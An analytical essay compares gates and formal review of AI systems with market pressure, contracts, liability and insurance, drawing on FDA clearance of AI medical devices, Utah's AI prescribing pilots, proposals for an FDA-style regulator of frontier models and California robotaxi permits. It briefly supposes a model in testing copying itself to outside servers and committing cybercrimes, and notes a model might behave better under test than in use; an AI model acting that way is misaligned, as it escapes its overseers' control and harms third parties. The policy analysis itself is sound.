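# Formal review and approval of AI systems compared with market pressure, contracts and liability

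## What reviews, gates, markets and contracts are supposed to do

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) takes two broad forms, and most AI products on sale face some of each. In formal oversight, a named body examines a system under written rules and sometimes must approve it before it can be sold. The other form relies on people and firms with their own reasons to care whether a system is safe: customers who can leave, business partners who write conditions into contracts, victims who can sue, insurers who would have to pay, and employees who object.

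Sources disagree about whether formal review or market pressure does more to improve safety. *Market Incentives for Safety*, a Harvard Business Review article about products and workplaces in general, argues that market forces make things safer than government edicts do, and that markets fail to create good incentives in only a small minority of cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) favors a larger role for government in overseeing frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. It describes self-regulation as an important first step but probably not enough, and proposes that governments consider licensing the deployment of such models and perhaps their development, while warning that overregulation could stifle innovation. Both positions could be right about different products. The economics of accidents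 can identify those products fairly exactly, but some of its terms need defining first.

### One fault and the ways to catch it

Suppose a small company sells water utilities an AI controller that reads sensors in a treatment plant and decides how much chlorine to add. When a sensor fails, a fault in the software makes it keep using the last reading, so the dose no longer follows the state of the water. One day the plant sends out water with too little chlorine to kill germs, and people in the town fall ill. Their illness is third-party harm because they neither sold nor bought the software.

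A review examines the system against stated criteria. If those criteria include sensor failure, an examiner who unplugs a sensor during a test run and watches the dose will find the fault. A review alone only produces a report, and the company may fix the fault, argue about it or ship anyway. A gate adds the power to stop the system from being used, so no utility may switch the controller on until a named body agrees. Reviews and gates make up a formal regime when written rules set out who decides, on what evidence and with what consequences. Such a regime can also include post-market monitoring, which means watching a product in use and acting on the faults that appear. For instance, every utility might have to report any day when the dose left its normal range.

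Informal oversight rests on custom, voluntary promises, staff objections or private talks with officials. An engineer at the company might notice the frozen reading and refuse to approve the release, or a health official might call the chief executive. Either can work within the hour, but the company doesn't have to heed them.

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors or rivals put on a company when they react to its safety record. For example, a utility that has a near miss might tell other utilities, which then buy from a competitor. For this to work, somebody has to notice the near miss and trace it to the controller. A contract lets the customer set terms with the company in advance. The utility can insist on a sensor-failure test before it pays, a warranty, or the right to cancel. But a contract protects mainly the parties who sign it, and the townspeople are not among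 them.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It has two main versions (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*). Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every accident it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The water company would pay under strict liability whenever its controller made people ill. Under negligence, it would pay only if a court decided that a careful company would have tested the software with a dead sensor. Both rules are also supposed to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for it will test first.

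Reviews, gates, markets and contracts can each produce a correction, meaning an observable change in a system, its release or its use that lowers risk and would not otherwise have happened. The last condition is the hardest to show.

### The two errors of a gate

Whoever runs a gate can pass a dangerous system or block a safe one. Drug regulators, who have faced this problem for decades, call approving a drug that does not work a Type I error and rejecting one that does a Type II error. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) explains why, with a fixed amount of evidence, reducing one error increases the other. A stricter threshold approves fewer ineffective drugs but rejects more effective ones, and a regulator could eliminate Type I errors by rejecting everything. Larger trials reduce both errors, but they take longer, cost more, and expose more patients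 to treatments that may be useless.

Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug and aim for about an 80% chance of passing an effective one, so about one effective drug in five fails. Montazerhodjat and Lo call these values somewhat arbitrary and note that they came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. They instead weighted each error by its harm, using American data on the burden of disease, and looked for the chance of passing an ineffective drug that gave the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, it was 27.9%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than the usual 2.5%. The exact figures depend on how one weighs illness against side effects, but under any reasonable weighting, a gate that applies the same standard to two products can be too strict for one and too lax for the other.

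The same goes for the chlorine controller. If the plant otherwise depends on a tired operator at three in the morning, and the software doses better than that operator whenever the sensors work, then each month of delay makes some people ill too. This second error is much harder to see because nobody will connect those illnesses with the delay. People harmed by an approved product can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, while most people who would have been better off with a blocked product do not know it exists.

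*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues from this asymmetry that the agency is systematically biased. Its best evidence is a story from Henry Miller, a physician who led the agency's review of recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong. *Drug Evaluations*, a University of California paper, likewise concludes that American drug testing puts enormous emphasis on wrongful approvals and largely ignores wrongful refusals.

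The essay comes from campaigners and cites only one supervisor, but the incentive it describes is plausible. Its further claim that wrongful approvals correct themselves deserves more caution. The essay argues that a bad drug leads to complaints, lawsuits and loss of reputation, whereas nothing draws attention to a good drug that stays off the market. It makes an exception for AIDS patients, who organised and made themselves heard. But wrongful approvals correct themselves only if the harm occurs in small amounts and doctors can trace it to its source. If the first visible failure is a catastrophe, the correction comes too late to be of much use.

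A blocked or delayed AI product is often easier to identify than an unapproved drug, because a company may launch a model in one country and hold it back in another. The reason can still be unclear. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, sorts such cases by cause and attributes nine of them mainly to something other than regulation.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

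Liability acts after harm, while a gate acts before it. The standard treatment of which is better is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell argues that the better choice depends on four factors: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run.

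The strongest argument for liability is that a court needs to know less than a regulator does. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A firm under strict liability bears that whole total, so it will choose the right amount of care, and the court needs to know only *h*. A regulator writing a safety rule has to know what precautions exist, what they cost and how well they work. If the firm knows these things and the regulator does not, the rule will often require the wrong precaution.

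AI developers surely know their own systems better than officials do, but it is less clear that they know the risks. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, in which case nobody has the knowledge that the argument for liability depends on. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that society relies largely on frontier developers to discover and understand these risks, and considers liability alone inadequate for them and in certain respects perverse. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly. This is a stronger argument for reviewing how companies look for dangers than for having officials prescribe the remedy.

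Liability deters less when an injurer has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, for whom an accident that brings $100,000 of liability is no worse than one that brings $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and engages too readily in the dangerous activity. Large firms have the same problem. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, only because its own loss stops at $100 million.

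Limited assets also discourage people from buying insurance to cover the shortfall. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards harm that he would never have had to pay for. In Shavell's model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk and whose assets fall short of the harm buys no cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

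Even a rich firm can escape a suit, because harm may be slow to appear or hard to trace. Someone in the town with a stomach complaint will probably attribute it to something they ate. If victims collect in only one case in four, a court could in principle restore the firm's incentive to take precautions by awarding four times the harm, but the larger award adds no incentive for a firm that could not pay for the harm once. Victims also have little reason to sue when the harm is smaller than the cost of suing. Shavell's 2008 article describes such a case, in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it. No victim sues, so the firm has no reason to take the precaution.

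Liability costs less to administer than review, even though lawsuits are expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But it spends that money only after harm has occurred, whereas a reviewer has to examine safe products as well as dangerous ones. Shavell (2012) shows that this gives the negligence rule a built-in advantage in enforcement cost, which also suggests that courts should examine a firm's conduct in more detail than regulators do. For rare and enormous accidents, liability is cheap to run because the accidents are rare, but weak because they are so large.

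Shavell judged that liability suits ordinary accidents, that serious hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation, and that the law already broadly follows this pattern. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) considers a regulator who knows too little and injurers who may escape suit or be unable to pay. Under these conditions, either liability or regulation can be the better tool, but using both is generally better still. Writers at Lawfare take a similar view of frontier AI. They give lawsuits an important but subsidiary role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

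Courts and regulators both make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that it may be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits entirely when an activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm expected from careless firms. More liability also does not necessarily lead to more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other firms that build products on it. Making the provider liable gives all of these firms a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers their profits and so the money they have to invest. The provider may simply pass the cost on through higher access fees. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety costs.

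### Customers and bystanders

The argument so far has ignored the market, but whether it can do so depends on who gets hurt. If customers know exactly how risky a product is, they will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller the right incentive even without liability law. Shavell makes this point in a 2008 article and adds that liability becomes useful when customers know less about the risk.

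*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews later economists' work on this idea. The less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further the seller's care tends to fall below the right level. Reputation can partly make up for poor information, though it works less well as competition increases. When rival products are close substitutes, firms may even compete too much on safety. The results are mixed, but Trout draws a fairly robust lesson from them: liability is less needed when the victims are customers, because the market already gives sellers some reason to take care. Trout works for an AI insurance company and goes on to argue for compulsory insurance, but this part of the argument does not depend on that proposal.

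Third parties get little of this protection. The people in the town cannot switch to another chlorine controller and may not know that the plant uses one. Trout's examples for frontier AI show how much harm to customers can differ from harm to third parties. In one, a coding agent introduces a bug into a customer's technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. That customer will complain, and other buyers will hear of it. In the other, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The developer has not released that model, so there are no customers who could stop buying it.

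Buyers sometimes bring bystanders' interests into a contract. For example, a utility that expects the town to sue it will ask its supplier harder questions. How far the contract reflects those interests depends on whether the buyer itself could be sued.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100bn of harm, so the expected harm is $1bn a year. A precaution costing $300m a year would halve the chance. This would reduce expected harm by $500m a year, for a net gain to society of $200m a year. The firm that runs the system has $10bn in assets and cares only about its expected costs, so it will take the precaution if doing so saves it more than $300m a year.

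| Arrangement | Firm's expected yearly payment without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Negligence, no insurance | $100m | $0 | $100m |
| Full insurance, premium based on risk | $1bn | $500m | $500m |
| Full insurance, same premium either way | $1bn | $1bn | $0 |

Under strict liability the firm can lose at most its $10bn, so halving a 1% chance of that loss reduces its expected loss by only $50m. That is less than the precaution costs, so the firm doesn't take it. It would need $60bn in assets before strict liability gave it a financial reason to do so. Negligence works somewhat better, as Shavell found in 1986, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts treat this precaution as proper care, $30bn in assets would be enough, which is still more than the firm has.

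Customers cannot make up the shortfall either. If a tenth of the harm fell on them, then even with a perfect understanding of the risk they would pay at most $50m a year more for the safer system. Together with the $50m from strict liability, that is a third of the cost of the precaution.

Full insurance solves the problem if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. With premiums based on risk, the firm pays every year for the chance of a remote disaster, and taking the precaution lowers its premium by $500m. Insurance has to be compulsory, because the firm pays $800m a year if it is insured and careful but expects to pay only $100m if it is uninsured and careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they cannot. The last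 row of the table shows the second case, in which the firm has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurers of a new technology have few past accidents to learn from, so this condition may not be met.

With a gate, a reviewer detects a missing precaution with probability *d* and withholds approval until the firm adds it. In millions of dollars, the gate yields 200*d* minus the cost of the review. That cost includes fees, staff time and the value lost when the gate holds up a safe system, which is the second error. If the total is $150m, the gate gains society $10m a year with *d* = 0.8 and loses it $110m with *d* = 0.2. It breaks even at *d* = 0.75, so a reviewer who misses more than one in four missing precautions does more harm than good at this cost. A cheaper review can be worthwhile even if it detects much less, since at a cost of $15m, *d* = 0.2 still leaves a gain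 of $25m.

All of this assumes that the firm would otherwise have skipped the precaution. If the firm would have taken it anyway, the gate gains nothing and the $150m is wasted. If *q* is the chance that the firm would have taken the precaution without the gate, the yield becomes 200*d*(1 − *q*) − 150. For the good reviewer, with *d* = 0.8, the small gain from gating a reckless firm becomes a loss once *q* passes about 6%, so the gate is a waste if the firm is even moderately careful.

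Even when the gate works, the firm does not bear the full cost of its system. After approval, it pays $300m for the precaution and expects another $50m in liability, while the full cost to society, including the remaining expected harm, is $800m. If the system is worth $500m a year, the firm will run it and society will lose $300m a year, even though the system passed review. Shavell made the general point in 1986 that a safety rule makes firms take the required precautions but does not charge them for the harm that remains, so they still take up dangerous activities too readily. Full insurance does charge for that harm, and this firm would shut the system down if it had to pay $800m a year.

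### What to ask of a real case

Nobody knows *d* outside invented examples, and estimates of the odds of a rare accident are mostly guesswork. We can still examine a particular review, lawsuit, contract or public outcry and ask what changed, what burdens it imposed, and what would have happened without it.

A change means that the company observably altered the product or its use, by rewriting the software, narrowing what it may do, delaying its release or withdrawing it. A published audit or a signed commitment does not count as a change, though it may lead to one. The drawbacks include fees, delay, products that never appeared, and any regulatory capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the firms it oversees, or some of them against their rivals.

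The main difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the water company repairs its sensor fault a month before an official examination. The examination may have prompted the repair, or the company's largest customer may have threatened to leave. Counting refusals does not settle the question, because a gate that has never refused a product may be useless, or it may have prompted every applicant to fix its product beforehand. Better evidence comes from the date of the repair, what the company's engineers wrote to each other at the time, and above all places where the same product went on sale without a gate.

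## Government clearance of AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA has authorized medical devices that contain AI since 1995, and had authorized more than 1,250 by April 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Most of them help doctors interpret scans or heart recordings. All of them needed authorization before they could be sold, but how much the FDA examines depends on the route a device takes.

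### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. Class I devices usually need no formal testing. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance, through a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices usually take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often with laboratory tests and a written comparison. Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 31.

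Lee, Kramer and colleagues noted in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025) that nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Many therefore reach hospitals with little or no testing on patients. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that clinical studies are missing because "it's not required, and so people don't do it." The maker of a program that looks for lung nodules might instead run it on several hundred stored scans with known diagnoses and compare the results with those of an earlier program. This comparison shows how well the software reads those scans, but gives little evidence of what a hurried radiologist does with the output or how the program copes with another hospital's scanner.

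AI software also changes more often than a pacemaker does, and a significant change to a 510(k) device normally requires a new application. The maker can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan lists planned changes, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner, and sets out how the maker will test each one and what results the new version must reach. If the FDA clears the device with the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Anything outside the plan still needs a new application.

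How well this works depends on the tests in the plan, because updates can introduce faults. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues traced half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software, and found that later software changes also contributed substantially. For devices with premarket approval, MedTech Dive reported on a study that linked modifications after approval to a 28% higher risk of recall, though the study could not show that the modifications caused the increase.

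### What the reviewers find

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA to waive 510(k) review for four types of program that detect, diagnose or triage suspicious findings on scans. Under the proposal, a company that already had a clearance could have released further products of these types without review if it monitored them after release and met conditions on transparency and training. The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and denied the petition on April 1, 2026.

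The refusal letter contains the best available evidence that 510(k) review makes a difference. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked at every application it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put each application on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the testing methods or results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software.

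A hold keeps a product off the market until the maker has answered the FDA's questions. Even experienced companies submitted deficient tests, so some would probably have sold their software based on those tests if nobody had stopped them. But the agency was defending its own powers, and the figure covers a single product code. It also includes both software that performed badly and software that was badly tested. If only the study was weak, the hold led to a better study and a later launch, but not a safer device. The FDA could settle much of this by publishing how often makers changed their software or narrowed its use during a hold. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organizations, as saying that the current system successfully filters out under-performing algorithms.

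The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. If so, market pressure might make much of the FDA's review unnecessary, because hospitals are expert customers. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software is used. When a program flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Even an expert buyer can therefore use a mediocre program for a long time without realizing it is mediocre.

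In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai bases its case on the harm done by delay. The company puts the projected American shortage of radiologists at up to 42,000 by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. It blames regulation for the difference. But Europe also requires authorization before sale, so that requirement alone cannot explain the gap. Stricter American standards or differences in what insurers pay for might explain it.

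The FDA's review can be fairly quick. According to FDA records, the agency received an application for one of Harrison.ai's triage programs on November 28, 2025, while the petition was pending, and cleared it 95 days later. The company also spent time and money preparing its evidence before it applied. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025.

In January 2026 the FDA announced changes meant to make its review of AI as flexible as the law allows, according to an addition to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Opens Comment on Rubrum Petition to Exempt Much AI from Review* (2025). In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which composes new text or images. As of April it had authorized no such device. Its discussion paper rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output would do.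 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but warns that poor calibration in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools. A set of stored scans is a reasonable test for a program that scores each scan, but the equivalent test for a program that can answer any question a patient types is much less clear.

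### What happens after clearance

Lee and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in late 2024 against the agency's recall database. They counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one recall, so a single device could have several. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and devices that worked slowly or stopped working caused 44. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

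Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Those 79 recalls involved only about thirty products, since about 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year.

The researchers then looked for features linked to recalls. They compared groups of devices by the odds of a recall, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds for devices with no reported clinical validation were 2.8 times those for devices with some (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If makers recalled 3% of validated devices, for instance, this ratio would imply about 8% for the others. The odds for devices from publicly traded companies were 5.9 times those for devices from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls and 98.7% of the recalled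 units.

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Their data fit this idea: 77.7% of recalled devices from established public companies and 96.9% of those from smaller public companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. Another possible explanation is that a large company's product runs in more hospitals, so more people can notice faults, and the company has staff dedicated to filing recalls. The analysis adjusted for validation, type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for how widely hospitals used each device.

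The finding on validation has a similar weakness, because a careful company may both run a clinical study and write better software. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), also makes the finding look less certain. It followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall (the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled) of devices with published studies. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one as large as Lee's. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information goes with a higher chance of recall, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports. The two studies cover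 largely the same devices, so they are not independent tests.

Reports on devices in use may be a better guide to the risk of recall. Devices flagged by a post-market monitoring tool had 4.28 times the hazard of recall, though this interval was also very wide (1.01 to 13.10). Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated 3.33 times the hazard (0.97 to 10.71). A test on stored scans cannot reveal incorrect use because no doctor or patient takes part.

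### What recalls can show

Under FDA rules, a recall occurs when a firm removes or corrects a marketed product that the agency considers in violation of the law. Chen and colleagues explain that firms normally act voluntarily and that the FDA rarely has to order a recall. For software, the correction may be just an update. A recall therefore means that a product passed clearance with a fault and that somebody later acted on it. The absence of recalls may mean either that a product is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

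Recalls also do not measure injuries. Dubin and colleagues point to a metal hip implant that did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, though of the two recalls, only the stapler's was in the most serious class. Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilization device, which had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall.

Comparing the two routes to market shows most clearly why it is risky to judge premarket review by recall rates. Dubin and colleagues tracked all medical devices, not only those using AI, that entered the market through either route between 2008 and 2017.

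| Route | Devices | Recalled by the end of 2019 | Recalled in the most serious class | Chance of recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% | 12.6% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% | 32.0% |

After allowing for time on the market, the hazard of recall was 2.7 times as high after premarket approval as after 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times as high for recalls in the most serious class. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards, so these figures are not evidence that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. Comparisons that favor more testing require the same caution.

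Even demanding premarket review misses many faults. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation* (Craven, 2026) describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% of them had had a serious recall. Most features of the devices and their supporting evidence did not predict these recalls. The main trials typically lasted six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval, so many faults appeared only after the trial had ended. One result supports better trials. Makers issued recalls of the most serious class for 33.3% of devices approved on studies with no control group, but for only 6.3% of those whose studies had a control group treated at the same time.

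These studies provide stronger support for closer monitoring after release than for any particular test beforehand. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, and Dai has suggested a limit of five years. None of the studies can measure how many faults 510(k) review prevents, because they don't include a group of similar AI devices sold without it, which Harrison.ai's exemption would have created.

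### Utah's staged checks on AI prescribing

Utah is testing a different approach, which reduces physician review in stages while patients are already using the system. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax certain rules for a company and collect evidence before the state decides whether to change the law. In October 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can write first-time prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. The service costs from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians check prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

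The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the day the service opens to customers. It says the state is not endorsing the technology. Anyone the AI physically harms can still seek a legal remedy under the laws the agreement leaves in force, so liability still applies alongside the physicians' checks.

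If physicians found no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With no serious errors among 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. That is probably good enough for skin creams, since the likely harms are mild and the patient can stop using the cream.

An earlier Utah pilot is harder to judge this way. It lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Finding no serious errors among these 1,250 patients would put the overall rate of serious error below about 1 in 400. But the checks would cover an average of fewer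 than seven patients per drug, so physicians could easily miss a problem with one drug.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May, the advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewing a prescription is not a routine task, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or missed a laboratory test. The AI may never receive this information, and a physician who checks the same incomplete record may miss the problem too.

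### An FDA for frontier AI

Since 2023, several proposals for regulating frontier models have taken the FDA as their example. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the comparison holds. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

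The combination of tests and a veto matters more than the veto alone. A firm tests more because the regulator sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself. The firm also has a reason to behave well because the same regulator will review its next product. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. By this standard, 510(k) clearance of AI software is a weak form of approval regulation because it combines a full veto with few tests on people. Its recall record is therefore limited evidence about how a drug-style regime would perform.

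Drug regulation depends on conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug is a specific molecule, and every batch should be the same. A frontier model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. The company making these changes may not have built the model and may know too little about it to test it properly. An unapproved drug on a shelf is also fairly harmless, whereas thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. Requiring approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that, so a regulator might have to approve the training itself.

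Carpenter and Ezell consider the difficulty of measuring harm perhaps the greatest obstacle. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and estimate its probability from a trial. Nobody has comparable statistics for a catastrophe caused by AI, and there may be harms that nobody has thought of yet. Testers who attack a model to find weaknesses tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in a test than in use.

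Strict approval requirements in one country offer limited protection if developers move to countries with looser rules, because the risks from what they build there can spread across borders. Enforcement is also hard, even for drugs. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

*Certified Safe (2024)* is more optimistic and proposes a scheme modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The scheme would address theft before release and give the regulator a clear, if crude, definition of what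 it regulates. But the paper describes writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments as major challenges, so Carpenter and Ezell's main objection remains.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the lack of knowledge about AI is a reason to require approval before sale. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A developer that can treat a fine as a business expense may still do the research if it cannot sell its product without it. This argument is good where useful experiments exist or a company could develop them, but weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

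The newsletter post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, part of a 2026 debate over federal approval of AI models, objects mainly to delay. It notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the 10 to 15 years include all the laboratory work and trials after a drug's discovery. The post's stronger arguments are that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to prove it safe for all of them, and that large companies can survive a long approval process more easily than small ones.

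Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The FDA's powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no general veto over new ones. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. It did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962. Statistics and the science of clinical trials developed over the same period.

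Regulation of frontier AI could develop in a similar way, beginning with registration, incident reports and shared testing methods. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could help a regulator detect them. Looser rules abroad would not necessarily prevail, since European drug regulation moved towards the stricter American model. The country was able to recover from the 1937 poisoning and pass a better law, but Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them, which is a serious weakness of this gradual approach.

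## Robotaxi permits in California, Texas and Arizona

Unlike AI medical devices, robotaxis face strict review in some American states and very little in others. In California, two state agencies must give approval before Waymo can charge passengers for driverless rides. Waymo runs much the same cars in Arizona and Texas, where the states rely largely on the company's own assurances.

### Four permissions in California

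A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs four permissions. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants three of them: to test with a trained driver at the wheel, to test with nobody at the wheel, and to deploy, which means opening the service to the public. A company applying to deploy must state the conditions its cars can handle, such as the area, road types and weather. The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company must apply again before it expands to a new area.

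A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may collect fares. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely, while the commission judges the company's plan for protecting passengers. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car, how they call for help, and what happens if a hostile stranger approaches.

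According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver and six had received a permit to test without one. Only three had ever received a permit to deploy without a driver.

Until April 2026, companies did not have to complete these stages in order or drive a set number of test miles. New rules require 50,000 test miles for an ordinary car at each stage. That is too few to show that a car is safe. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about one police-reported crash every 250,000 miles. A car that completes 50,000 miles without a crash could still, at 95% confidence, have a crash rate 15 times that of those drivers. Most of the evidence will therefore have to come from the safety case, a structured argument that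 the vehicle is safe, with the evidence for it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes this requirement, which is also new.

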